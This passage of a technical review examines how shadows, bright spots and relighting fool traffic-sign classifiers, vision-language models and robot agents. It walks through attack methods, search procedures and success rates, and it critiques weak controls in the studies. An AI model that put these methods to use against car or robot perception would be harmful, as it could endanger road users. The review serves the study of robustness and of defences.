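| 0.55 | 24% | 93.18% | 84.25% | 169 | 188 |
| 0.70 | 41% | 72.71% | 66.73% | 293 | 343 |

The attack was run on every test image, so robust accuracy is 100 per cent minus the attack's success rate. At the average real-world darkness, it is under 2 per cent on LISA and 9.5 per cent on GTSRB. Even the weakest shadow tested, which removes just over half of the light, fools each network on about two-thirds of the images or more. The query counts include only successful attacks, so they understate the number of queries used at high $k$, where many searches failed.

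Triangular shadows work nearly as well as more complicated shapes. Using nine corners instead of three raised the attack's success rate from about 98 to 99.6 per cent on LISA and from about 91 to 97.6 per cent on GTSRB, but nine-cornered shadows look unnatural and are hard to cast with a real object.

Zhong and colleagues report no success rate for random triangles, a comparison that Zhang and colleagues did make for faces. The query counts give a rough idea of it. The swarm starts from random positions, and on LISA the darkest shadows succeeded after an average of 27 queries, so harmful dark triangles can't be very rare. At $k = 0.70$ the search needs more than ten times as many queries, which suggests that a faint shadow has to fall in just the right place. Ordinary branches and poles cast shadows from the same family of shapes, but nobody optimises them, so how often they fool a sign reader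 depends on the unreported success rates of random triangles.

The choice of test images also limits the results. Some photographs in both collections were already very dark or had shadows on the sign, and Zhong and colleagues removed every image whose sign area had a mean L below 120. That is roughly a middle grey if L runs from 0 to 255 in their software, as is common. They don't report how many images they removed. The success rates therefore cover only well-lit signs with one added shadow, not dim scenes or signs that were already partly in shade.

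In a simulation of the sun's movement, a fixed object cast a shadow on eight German speed-limit signs, and the wrong reading lasted between a few dozen seconds and several minutes around the chosen time. In one simulated morning, the network read a 30 sign as 80 for about two minutes, then as 20 for three-quarters of a minute, and correctly before and after. A lamp post's shadow that crosses a sign every morning moves in the same way, so a natural failure of this kind would probably be brief too, and an engineer who checked the sign an hour later would find nothing wrong.

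### The videos

Outdoors, Zhong and colleagues tested one sign, a US speed limit of 25, in a 220-frame video taken while the camera moved towards it. The network misread all 220 frames, and in 95.91 per cent of them it gave the same answer, a speed limit of 35. Indoors they put four speed-limit signs in a dark stairwell, lit them with a flashlight and recorded 100 frames of each:

| Limit on the sign (mph) | Misread frames out of 100 | Most frequent wrong answer | Frames with that answer |
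|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | a limit of 35 | 88 |
| 30 | 100 | a limit of 35 | 93 |
| 35 | 95 | a limit of 30 | 71 |
| 45 | 100 | a warning of traffic lights ahead | 76 |

There are five recordings in total. The frames within a recording show the same sign under the same light, so the 220 misread frames are much weaker evidence than 220 independent tests would be. The videos do show that a real shadow can keep producing the same wrong label over a range of distances, which the digital test could not show. In the outdoor test, the researchers drew the box around the sign by hand in every frame before passing the crop to the network, whereas a car would have to find the sign itself.

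Zhong and colleagues name two limits of their attack. First, it needs one strong light source. In poor light, or with several lamps that fill in each other's shadows, the shadow is faint, $k$ is high and the success rate falls. Second, the attacker can't choose which wrong label the network gives, probably because darkening a triangle pushes the network's output in too few directions. This matters less in practice than it might seem, since the network consistently read the 25 as a 35.

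### Adding light instead of blocking it

*Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous* (Hsiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) attacks signs with a bright spot, such as a reflection of the sun or a flashlight beam, instead of a shadow. Applying the LAB rule with a brightening factor didn't reproduce the change in colour saturation that real light caused on red areas or the reflections it caused on black ones, so the team trained a network to draw the light. The network takes a clean photo and a mask that marks the lit area, and outputs the change to add to each pixel. For the digital tests, the team made the training examples by adjusting the colour values of four images per class by hand until the result looked like light, then placing such spots at random positions and sizes, rather than by photographing lit signs.

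Hsiao and colleagues use a circular spot, so they search over three numbers, the two coordinates of its centre and its radius. Zeroth-order optimisation, which had failed on the triangle corners, worked here. When they computed the loss for a circle at each position on one photo, it varied smoothly enough for the method to follow it upward. Where the loss was flat, they restarted from a random point. They report that the method does slightly worse than a particle swarm over the first few queries and better after that.

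They sorted the photographs by mean L, presumably on a scale of 0 to 100. They called those between 10 and 30 night images and those above 60 day images, and dropped the rest. The table gives success rates after 120 queries, which they chose as an efficient number. Network 1 has the same design as the networks that Zhong and colleagues attacked, and network 2 is a stronger public model.

| Images | Network | Clean accuracy | Attack success, day | Attack success, night |
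|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 1 | 91.5% day, 93.3% night | 65.1% | 94.2% |
| GTSRB | 2 | 98.5% day, 98.8% night | 60.9% | 93.4% |
| LISA | 1 | 99.9% day, 99.2% night | 82.2% | 87.3% |
| LISA | 2 | 99.9% day, 99.2% night | 73.0% | 98.8% |

Without an added spot, the networks recognized signs about as well in the night images as in the day images, at least at this level of darkness and with these training sets. Adding one small bright circle to the night images fooled the networks nearly every time. A good score on dim photographs therefore does not show that a network can cope with a headlight reflection on a dim sign.

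In Hsiao and colleagues' tests, both LISA networks were easier to fool at night, by 26 points for network 2. This doesn't quite fit their statement that LISA does not show the jump at night that GTSRB shows. They attribute that difference between the datasets to the many night images in LISA's training data.

The two studies kept different images and gave the search different budgets, so the day column does not show that added light is weaker than shadow. The shape of the spot also matters. On 100 images from each set, again with 120 queries, circles of light had success rates of 81.3 per cent on GTSRB and 63.2 per cent on LISA, compared with 68.8 and 29.5 per cent for triangles. Hsiao and colleagues suggest that this is because perfect circles are rare in training photographs. A simpler reason may be that a triangle has twice as many numbers to search, and 120 queries are not enough for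 it.

For the physical test, the researchers fine-tuned the light-drawing network on footage of each of four signs in use on their campus, then lit the signs with reflected sunlight by day and a flashlight at night. The classifier misread all four signs under both lights. It mistook a general warning sign for a right-of-way sign with 62 per cent confidence by day and 99 per cent at night. The test is about as small as the one in the shadow videos, but the night result extends the threat to hours when the sun cannot cast a shadow.

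*Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* (Khan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tests shadows, light patches and simulated obstructions that cover part of the sign, all added digitally to images from GTSRB and a second sign collection, PTSD. The targets include both specialised sign networks and general-purpose ones. Khan and colleagues report high success rates for the attacks overall. The most resistant networks, especially against the changes of light, contained spatial transformers, which are modules that learn to crop, rotate and rescale the picture before the rest of the network classifies it.

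The results of Hsiao and colleagues partly test this. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023), the public code behind network 2 alternates ordinary convolutional layers with spatial transformers. By day, network 2 was harder to fool than network 1, by 4 points on GTSRB and 9 on LISA. At night, the advantage disappeared on GTSRB and reversed on LISA. So the benefit is modest, and it may depend on how bright the rest of the sign is.

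### One shadow for a whole approach

A car sees a sign in many frames as it approaches, so a shadow that fools the network in only one of them may be harmless. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, search for one shadow that works across an entire approach. GTSRB suits this because its pictures come in sequences of 30 frames, each sequence showing one real sign from a changing distance. The team held back about 196 of the 1,306 sequences (15 per cent) for the attack, and the classifier's accuracy on them without shadows was 97.3 per cent.

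The shadow is a triangle or a four-cornered shape that reduces L by 10 to 70 per cent, and its shape and darkness are the same in all 30 frames. A genetic algorithm starts with random shadows, keeps the better-scoring half, combines and slightly alters those to produce new candidates, and repeats. One part of the score depends on the classifier's confidence in the true label. The other rewards shadows that shift the attention map of a second network, a vision transformer trained with the DINO method. An attention map shows which parts of the picture weigh most in the network's computation.

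An attack counts as a success only if the classifier misreads at least a set number of the 30 frames:

| Frames misread | Triangle, confidence only | Triangle, with attention | Four corners, confidence only | Four corners, with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 17 | 65.7% | 84.2% | 70.4% | 87.5% |
| At least 27 | 50.6% | 64.2% | 55.1% | 68.3% |
| At least 29 | 40.4% | 52.3% | 45.5% | 56.9% |

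The attack's success rate is about 30 points lower when the shadow must cause a misreading in nearly every frame rather than in a simple majority. Still, for more than half of the signs, a single shadow caused misreadings in at least 29 frames.

The gain of 11 to 18 points from attention may be overstated. In the published formula, the confidence term is lowest when the classifier is sure of the right answer, and the algorithm keeps the candidates with the lowest total. This may only be a mistake in the write-up, since MohajerAnsari and colleagues also describe the aim as maximising the loss. But if the code follows the formula, the search without attention favoured harmless shadows and succeeded mostly by luck, which makes attention look more useful than it is.

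The geometry is also unrealistic. The team crops every frame to the sign and scales the crop to the same size, then adds a shadow that grows over the sequence, for example from 60 to 100 per cent, to imitate the approach to the sign. But a real shadow covers the same part of the sign from 50 metres as from 10, so it should not grow after cropping. The images are also purely digital, and nobody has reproduced one of the sequences on a road.

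### From a classifier to a car

Reading a sign takes two steps, finding it in the camera frame and naming it. Some systems do both with a single network, which is fast but performs worse as the number of sign types grows. Others use one network to find anything that looks like a sign and another to classify it. The attacks described so far all target the naming step, after the sign has been found. Pavlitska and colleagues list the shadow attack as tested on classification but not on detection, and so does *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025). The survey also notes that most attacks on sign recognition target classifiers, and that a car can't use laser sensors instead because only a camera can read a sign.

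The digital tests also differ from a real attack in the access they assume. Zhong and colleagues ran their search on the same network they were testing and used its confidence scores, which a production car doesn't normally show to outsiders. An attacker would have to compute the shadow on a substitute network and hope that it transfers. Attacks did transfer in the face tests from the previous section, but those tests involved a different task and a different kind of light.

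Researchers have fooled commercial sign readers by means other than shadows. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports printed signs that consistently misled a production car in real driving conditions. Pavlitska and colleagues describe the printed changes as resembling grey shadows on speed-limit signs, but the changes are ink and look the same at any hour. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) reports that the Mobileye 630 PRO, a commercial driver-assistance device, announced a traffic sign that was only an image projected from a drone. That attack used light, but it created a sign where there was none, which a shadow can't do.

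In the broadest test on production cars, printed patches meant to hide a sign from the system rarely worked. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reproduced three published attacks of this kind. The researchers computed the patches on two public networks and drove four recent car models past patched stop signs and 25 mph signs, three times for each combination. Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time and two succeeded every time, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, whereas the original studies had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer between academic networks.

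Wang and colleagues found that part of the explanation is probably that cars remember signs. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still acted as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack works at each with an independent probability of 0.9, its average success rate over frames is 90 per cent, but it hides the sign throughout only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent, of the time. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results with a measure that accounts for this memory, some success rates of roughly 50 to 90 per cent dropped to 6.6 per cent or less. Making a false sign appear is easier, because the attack needs to succeed at only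 one of the ten moments.

To turn a 25 into a 35, a shadow must prevent every correct reading and produce the wrong one at least once. By that standard, the outdoor video of Zhong and colleagues looks strong, because the recognizer misread all 220 frames. The sequence attack looks weaker than its headline figure of 87.5 per cent, because even its strictest threshold allows one correct frame. It is unclear whether one frame would be enough for the car to store the sign, since Wang and colleagues showed their signs for at least a second. They also tested only in bright afternoon sun and at 5 mph, and they used no shadows.

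Newer attacks with light come closer to targeting whole systems. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) shine infrared light on signs through a printed film. People can't see the pattern, but many car cameras can detect it because manufacturers often leave out the infrared filter to help the camera at night. They tested the attack on both single-network and two-step recognizers, and from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h, with success rates of up to 100 per cent. They informed Mercedes, Mobileye and Tesla, but this doesn't show that the attack fools those companies' cars. *Trapped by Their Own Light* (2025) describes patches of retroreflective material, which sends light back to its source. The patches disturb sign recognition only while the victim's own headlights shine on them. Both attacks add light that was probably absent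 from the sign images used to train the classifier, so they are closer to the bright spots of Hsiao and colleagues than to shadows.

The closest thing to a shadow test on a complete driving system concerns lane markings. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) uses strips of sunlight inside a shaded area, which lane-detection networks mistake for painted lines. The tests ran in a simulator with Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, on a miniature road, and in a field trial on private ground. The strips produced false lanes in several types of detector and affected steering dangerously in the simulated drives. The result doesn't settle how a car would treat a shaded speed-limit sign, because lane keeping responds continuously to the camera image and has no single object to store and act on later.

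## How do relighting attacks affect vision-language models?

The classifiers in the previous section can name only road signs. A vision-language model processes pictures together with text, so it can name almost any object, describe a scene or answer questions about it. The simplest kind follows CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP has one network that turns a picture into an embedding and another that does the same for a phrase, and training moves each picture's embedding closer to that of its caption. To classify a photo, CLIP compares the photo's embedding with those of a list of labels and picks the most similar label. Generative models such as LLaVA and BLIP-2 pass the output of a CLIP-type image network to a language model, which writes the caption or answer.

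The nine-coefficient formula for relighting faces requires the surface normal at every point, which is much harder to estimate in a photo of a cluttered kitchen than in a portrait. Attackers have therefore replaced the formula with a neural network trained to relight photographs.

### A diffusion model in place of the lighting formula

Both 2025 attacks use IC-Light, a diffusion model by Lvmin Zhang, Anyi Rao and Maneesh Agrawala. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a picture remains. IC-Light takes the photo to relight and a description of the new light, which can be text or a second picture. It compresses these inputs into a shorter code, does the denoising on that code and decodes the result into pixels. It never computes an albedo or a surface normal.

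Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Light as Deception* that IC-Light's training relies on the fact that light adds. The grey wall from the first section has brightness 0.60 under the lamp alone, 0.12 under the ambient light alone and 0.72 under both. Training requires IC-Light's outputs to add up in the same way, so the pictures relit by two separate sources must sum to the picture relit by both. This discourages the network from altering a surface in one light but not in another, but it doesn't stop the network from altering the surface the same way in every light. If it always changed the wall's albedo from 0.6 to 0.5, the three brightnesses would be 0.50, 0.10 and 0.60, which still add up.

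The quotient formula for faces multiplies the original pixels, so it preserves details such as freckles. IC-Light redraws the whole picture, and only its training keeps those details in place. Yang and colleagues show that IC-Light's two standard modes, which take the light from a text description or a background photo, also change the picture's background, and they call both unsuitable for attacks for that reason.

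### Three lamps and an evolutionary search

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, describe the light with a few soft spots on a map the size of the photo. Spot $i$ has a centre $(x_i, y_i)$, an intensity $I_i$ and a radius $r_i$, and the light at point $z$ is the sum over the spots:

$$F(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-(x_i,y_i)\|^2}{2r_i^2}\right)$$

The light from each spot falls to 61 per cent of its peak one radius from the centre and to 14 per cent at two radii. The main tests use three spots, so the attacker searches over twelve numbers. The spots lie on a flat map and have no depth, although Liu and colleagues call them point light sources. IC-Light therefore determines how a spot at the upper left lights a sofa, for example.

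The search, called the Illumination Transformation Attack, uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that needs no derivatives. It keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over the twelve numbers and draws 20 candidates from it. IC-Light relights the photo for each candidate, and the candidate's score is the probability the target model then gives the correct label. The method moves the centre of the distribution towards the better candidates, adjusts its width and shape, and draws again, for up to 200 rounds, or 4,000 relit copies of one photo. The supplement to *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) reports about 40 minutes of GPU time per photo.

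Two extra terms are meant to keep the pictures plausible. One is LPIPS, which compares the relit photo with the original using the features of a pre-trained network and matches human judgments of similarity better than pixel differences do. The other penalizes spots that crowd together. However, the published formula adds both terms to the loss that the attack raises, and the supplement maximizes the total. Taken literally, this favors pictures that differ more from the original and spots that crowd together. The code may well have the right sign, but the paper leaves it unclear how close the search kept the pictures to the originals.

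Liu and colleagues attacked four CLIP-type models on 300 photos from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, with 80 possible labels. They also relit the photos with random spots of light, without a search. OpenAI's vision-language model GPT-4o graded how natural the pictures looked on a 4-point scale, and the original photos scored 3.65.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, random light | Accuracy, chosen light | Naturalness, random | Naturalness, chosen |
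|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% | 2.56 | 2.11 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% | 2.24 | 2.15 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% | 2.48 | 2.17 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% | 2.33 | 2.15 |

Random relighting alone accounts for between a third and three-fifths of each drop. For FaceNet, randomly changing the nine lighting coefficients had almost no effect until the change was very large. Either CLIP-type models handle ordinary changes of light much worse than a face recogniser does, or IC-Light changes more than the light when it redraws a photo. The naturalness scores support the second explanation, since they fall by more than a point even under random relighting.

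On the same photos, the shadow triangles of Zhong and colleagues lowered accuracy by 3 to 16 points, and the bright spots of Hsiao and colleagues lowered it by at most 3. GPT-4o graded these pictures about the same as the optimised relit ones, so the relighting attack is stronger but not clearly more natural.

Liu and colleagues attacked generative models with images that had already fooled the matching image network. This is easier than the usual transfer attack because the attacker already has the part of the model that processes images. Caption scores, as judged by GPT-4, fell by roughly 10 to 16 points out of 100 under lighting chosen for the attack and by 3 to 10 under random lighting.

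### Letting GPT-4o pick the colours

Yang and colleagues give IC-Light a picture that contains only light, a smooth gradient from one colour to another. GPT-4o selects the two colours and the gradient's direction based on the photo. One search then adjusts the colours, and a second adjusts every pixel of the picture. Both searches use derivatives computed through IC-Light, which Liu and colleagues had regarded as impractical.

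They attacked three models, CLIPCap, BLIP and BLIP-2, with 1,000 photos from each collection. For BLIP-2 on COCO they also switched off parts of the attack. The scores below are CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people:

| Version of the attack | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Original photos | 1.330 |
| Search over the colours only | 1.136 |
| Search over the pixels of the light picture only | 0.868 |
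| Both searches, random starting colours | 0.829 |
| Both searches, GPT-4o's starting colours | 0.811 |

GPT-4o's advice contributes 0.018 of a total drop of 0.519, so the language model in the paper's subtitle adds little to the attack's strength. Most of the drop comes from the search over individual pixels of the light picture. This search can produce any pattern that IC-Light will accept as light, not just gradients, and few of those patterns would come from a lamp. The study reports no results for relighting without a search, so it can't separate the effect of an ordinary gradient from that of an optimised one.

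The instructions to GPT-4o also weaken the claim that the relighting looks natural. Yang and colleagues say that GPT-4o recommends colours suited to the scene, but their prompt asks for colours and a direction that "effectively obscure the details in the image", and suggests black as an option. If the details are obscured, a wrong caption is unsurprising, and a person might write one too.

They check naturalness with NIQE, an automatic score that compares a picture's pixel statistics with those of ordinary photographs (lower is better). In the caption tests on COCO, the relit photos for BLIP-2 scored 8.35 and the originals 9.52, which would mean the attacked pictures were more natural than the real ones. For BLIP, the relit photos scored 9.78 and the originals 5.79. Because the results for the same method point in opposite directions, they are weak evidence either way, and NIQE doesn't measure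 whether relighting preserved what the photo shows.

The attack was stronger than six earlier lighting and colour attacks in most comparisons. For instance, it lowered BLIP's accuracy on questions about COCO photos from 86.5 to 58.3 per cent, while an earlier attack, EdgeFool, lowered it to 58.5 per cent.

### A coloured triangle from a flashlight

*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a physical attack that shines a triangle of coloured light on an object and does not use IC-Light. The triangle has nine parameters: two for its position, one for its size, three for its colour and three angles that place its corners on a circle. The circle's radius is at most a fifth of the image's shorter side, so in a square image the triangle covers at most about 5 per cent of the area. A genetic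 algorithm with 50 candidates and up to 200 generations searches for a triangle that lowers the model's confidence in the right label and spreads its confidence over many wrong ones.

Zhao and colleagues used the same 300 photos and the same models as Liu and colleagues. Accuracy fell to 29 per cent for OpenCLIP, 23 for Meta-CLIP, 36 for EVA-CLIP and 11 for OpenAI CLIP. The next table shows the share of questions about the photos that the generative models answered correctly, as judged by GPT-4.

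| Model | Original photos | Random relighting | Chosen relighting | Coloured triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68% | 59% | 48% | 24% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 64% | 50% | 43% | 26% |
| OpenFlamingo | 45% | 40% | 19% | 3% |
| BLIP-2 (ViT-L) | 63% | 48% | 38% | 6% |
| BLIP-2 (ViT-G) | 54% | 51% | 33% | 10% |
| InstructBLIP | 68% | 57% | 44% | 15% |

Scores as low as 3 per cent look odd, because one of the published examples is a yes-or-no question (whether a pizza is sitting on wood), and a model guessing blindly would get half of such questions right. Either there were few yes-or-no questions, the judge was strict, or the triangle misleads a model more than hiding the picture would.

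The triangle in the digital test also doesn't behave like real light. The attack lays any colour, including black, over the photo at half opacity. A real flashlight adds light in proportion to the albedo, so it hardly brightens a black surface and can't darken anything. Zhao and colleagues report no results for randomly placed triangles and no naturalness scores. They do show that a better search matters a good deal. OpenCLIP kept 44 per cent accuracy instead of 29 when the genetic algorithm minimised only the plain probability of the correct label. This attack also had up to 10,000 tries per photo, against 4,000 for the relighting attack, so part of the difference between them may come from the search.

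The physical test used a flashlight with a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cutout in front of it, and a phone on a tripod filmed objects for five to seven seconds. Under this light, models called a backpack a vase and a computer mouse a remote control. The evidence is mostly selected frames, with a success rate per video for the CLIP-type models. OpenAI CLIP was the easiest to fool digitally and EVA-CLIP the hardest, but with the flashlight EVA-CLIP was easier to fool than OpenAI CLIP. With so few objects this could be chance, but the digital ranking isn't a safe guide to the physical one.

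The newest model attacked in the three studies is LLaVA-1.6, from 2024, and the others date from 2021 to 2023. The studies used GPT-4 and GPT-4o only as judges and as a source of colours. Larger models lost less in the relighting test, where EVA-CLIP lost 14 points and the much smaller OpenCLIP lost 51. But EVA-CLIP lost 62 points to the coloured triangle, so size may help against soft changes across the whole scene and do little against a hard-edged patch of colour. These results don't show how a frontier model of 2026 would fare.

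### Is the object still there?

A wrong answer shows a weakness to light only if the picture still shows the same object and a person could still name it. The relighting studies don't establish this, and neither used human raters. The LPIPS term, the CLIP similarity that Yang and colleagues add to their loss, and the NIQE score all measure resemblance or pixel statistics. A small object can become unrecognizable or turn into something else without changing any of them much.

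GPT-4o's grades come closest to a human check, but they cover naturalness, physical consistency and whether the picture looked like an attack, not whether the banana is still recognisable. GPT-4o is also a vision-language model, so if such models are bad at recognising objects under strange light, it is unreliable for judging what a strangely lit picture contains.

Two simple controls would make these results much easier to interpret. IC-Light could redraw each photo under its own original light, as nearly as possible, so that any loss of accuracy would come from the redrawing. People could also label the relit pictures, so that only failures on pictures they get right are counted. Liu and colleagues compared their attack with the original photos and with random relighting, but neither comparison isolates the effect of redrawing or shows whether people can still recognize the relit pictures.

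OpenCLIP's 26-point drop under random relighting is an upper limit on the harm done by ordinary variation in IC-Light's light, because IC-Light also redraws the photo. The search adds another 25 points to the drop, which is better evidence of a weakness, since the redrawing happens in both conditions. But a search over 4,000 redrawn pictures will also find those in which the object came out badly. Although there are few flashlight videos, they are the strongest evidence in this group that light alone can mislead these models, because a flashlight changes the light without redrawing the object.

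None of the three studies fine-tuned a model on its attacked pictures, so there are no results on whether such training helps with relit pictures or real photographs. The closest thing to a defence comes from work on robots.

### Robots and household agents

*Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attacks two agents, SPOC and FLaRe, that follow spoken-style instructions such as finding an object in a simulated home. The attacker controls only the brightness of the whole home. The static attack repeatedly tries a slightly brighter and a slightly darker setting and keeps whichever leads the agent further astray. The dynamic attack also switches the light on or off whenever that would turn the agent away from its goal. Among episodes in which the agent succeeded without an attack, attack success rates were 12 to 75 per cent for random brightness, 47 to 100 per cent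 for the static attack and 53 to 100 per cent for the two attacks combined.

These rates probably overstate the effect of light. The allowed range starts at zero, so the lighting set includes a completely dark home, where nothing is visible. The agents also choose their actions with some randomness, and the static search stops at the first failure. If an episode fails by chance one time in ten, 20 repeats under the same light would produce at least one failure 88 per cent of the time. The published percentages suggest that outcomes vary between runs. For SPOC's object search, which had 200 episodes, 23.23 per cent (random) and 60.38 per cent (static) can't both be shares of the same set of successful episodes.

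A real camera would also undo much of this attack. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) reports that when room light fell to less than a tenth, the average brightness of a robot's camera image changed by 3 per cent, because the camera adjusted its exposure. The success rates of four control policies for a small robot arm did not detectably change, though the test was too small to rule out a drop of 10 percentage points. Simulators usually change the rendered image directly and skip the camera's adjustment, which may be why lighting is among the most harmful changes in some simulated tests but among the milder ones on a real arm.

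Exposure control can't undo a spotlight, because a spotlight changes one part of the scene relative to another. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) attacked vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output movements. They searched over a lamp's colour, intensity, height and beam width to make a robot arm fail its task. On three sets of simulated tasks, SmolVLA succeeded in 81, 89 and 58 per cent of attempts under standard light, in 15, 8 and 22 per cent under random spotlights, and in none under the optimised spotlight. The simulator leaves every object in place, so the failures don't come from objects being redrawn. SmolVLA had trained without any variation in light, which probably explains why random spotlights caused most of the drop in success.

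They then trained against the attack and tested on a real robot arm, with the camera's automatic exposure and white balance on. In the first task, the arm had to put a red ball in a bin, and in the second, it had to pick the red or the blue ball as instructed. The table shows success rates for SmolVLA over 40 attempts at the first task and 80 at the second.

| Changes to the training images | One ball, lab light | One ball, spotlight | Red or blue, lab light | Red or blue, spotlight |
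|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| Hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, sharpness | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| The same without hue | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |

Random hue shifts during training can turn a red ball blue while the instruction still has the word "red", so the model learned to ignore colour. In simulation, it did as well on grey images as on coloured ones. The defence would have seemed successful if judged only on the one-ball task.

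Watanabe and colleagues describe their training without hue changes as adversarial and define it with the worst-case formula. In practice they draw the lighting changes at random, because searching for the worst ones would take too much computation, so the method is random lighting augmentation. It helped against coloured spotlights even though it never shifted the hue, and it raised success under ordinary lab light from 78.8 to 95.0 per cent. The gain under lab light was measured with a real camera, but in a single laboratory and presumably under much the same light as the robot's training demonstrations. Success for the other model they trained, π0.5, rose from 18.8 to 55.0 per cent under the spotlight in the two-ball task but barely rose under lab light (47.5 to 51.3), mostly because the model kept picking the wrong colour however it was trained.

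## How does an attacker's light differ from daylight, indoor light and night?

An attacker can only choose light that the attack method can produce. The face attacks describe light with nine numbers, the shadow attack uses a triangle and a darkness factor, and two of the attacks on vision-language models use whatever lighting IC-Light can generate. Sunlight, room light and headlights all change images in ways that some of these methods can't imitate, and training on a method's output doesn't expose a model to the effects that the method leaves out.

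### Daylight

By day, the sun lights an outdoor scene with a nearly parallel beam, and the sky adds weaker light from all around. In a shadow, the beam is blocked but most of the skylight remains, so how dark the shadow is depends on the relative strength of the two.

That balance changes with the sun's height. Suppose a sign stands upright facing the sun, the beam has strength 1 and the ambient light has strength 0.2, as in the example of the grey wall. When the sun is 20 degrees above the horizon, it strikes the sign almost squarely (the cosine is 0.94), and a full shadow leaves 0.2/1.14, or 18 per cent of the light. At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, and the shadow leaves 0.2/0.7, or 29 per cent. For white paint, these shadows have a darkness factor $k$ of about 0.48 and 0.60. At $k = 0.60$ the attack of Zhong and colleagues still succeeded on 89 per cent of the LISA images and 80 per cent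 of the GTSRB images, so a shadow can be harmful even when the sun is high. The example slightly understates the share of light left at 20 degrees, because the beam from a low sun crosses more air and arrives weaker and redder. Under a fully overcast sky there is no beam, and a branch casts hardly any shadow.

Skylight is bluer than sunlight, which gives outdoor shadows a blue tint. In the photographs that Zhong and colleagues measured, shadow reduced the B channel to 0.90 times its unshaded value. Image software usually stores B with 128 added, so a neutral grey has the value 128. If the ratio refers to stored values, as seems likely, a grey surface in shadow moves from 128 to about 115, a shift of 13 units towards blue that people can easily see. The standard deviation of the ratio was 0.07, or roughly 9 units, so some shadows had almost no tint and others a strong one. The attack's rule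 produces neither the tint nor this variation.

Real shadows also have soft edges. The sun is about half a degree wide in the sky, so the rim of a shadow, where only part of the sun is hidden, is about 1/108 as wide as the distance from the object to the surface. Zhong and colleagues placed their simulated cardboard one metre from the sign, which gives a rim of about 9 millimetres and an almost sharp edge. The shadow of a branch ten metres away has a rim of 9 centimetres. If the branch is only 5 centimetres thick, it hides at most about two-thirds of the sun from any point on the sign, so its shadow is faint as well as blurred. Attack shadows are therefore sharper and darker than many shadows cast by trees and wires, mainly because an attacker can put the cardboard close to the sign.

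### One shadow needs several darkness factors

The LAB rule multiplies lightness by one factor over the whole shaded area, but lightness is not proportional to luminance. Solving the standard formula for luminance gives $((L+16)/116)^3$ as a share of white's, for L above 8 on a scale of 0 to 100. The share of its light that a surface keeps in the LAB shadow is therefore

$$\left(\frac{kL+16}{L+16}\right)^3$$

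With $k = 0.43$, the average from the real photographs, this gives:

| L before the shadow | Luminance before | Luminance after | Share of light kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (near black) | 3.0% | 1.0% | 32% |
| 50 | 18.4% | 3.4% | 18% |
| 70 | 40.7% | 6.3% | 15% |
| 90 (near white) | 76.3% | 10.5% | 14% |

A real shadow dims all matte surfaces under it by nearly the same factor. White paint that reflects 25 times as much light as the black digits beside it still does so in the shade. In the LAB shadow the ratio drops to about 11, so the digits stand out less than they would in a real shadow. A camera can also reduce contrast in dark areas, through stray light in the lens or its own processing, so the ratio in a photograph of a real shadow may fall between these two values. The attack doesn't depend on this error, since real shadows fooled the recognizer in the videos.

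A single real shadow also gives different values of $k$ on different paints. If the shadow leaves 15 per cent of the light, $k$ is 0.45 on near-white paint, 0.38 at L = 50 and 0.28 at L = 30. Part of the wide spread of $k$ in the shadow photographs must therefore come from the surfaces rather than the light. Zhong and colleagues list the material as one cause, along with the light sources, the geometry of the scene and the camera. Before attacking a real sign, they cast a trial shadow on it to measure $k$, but that still gives one number for a sign with several paints.

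The LAB rule also gets strong colours wrong. A neutral shadow reduces red, green and blue light by the same proportion, which pulls A and B towards zero, but the LAB rule lowers L and leaves A and B unchanged. For example, the red of a sign's rim might have L = 45, A = 60 and B = 40. A real shadow that leaves 15 per cent of the light would bring A to about 32 and B to about 20. The LAB rule at 0.43 makes the blue component slightly negative, which is impossible, so the software must substitute a colour it can display. Hsiao and colleagues had a related problem with red areas when they used the same rule to brighten a sign.

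### Indoor light

A lit office has perhaps 300 to 500 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface), compared with around 100,000 in direct sun. Cameras compensate for most of that difference, but they can't correct for how the lamps are arranged.

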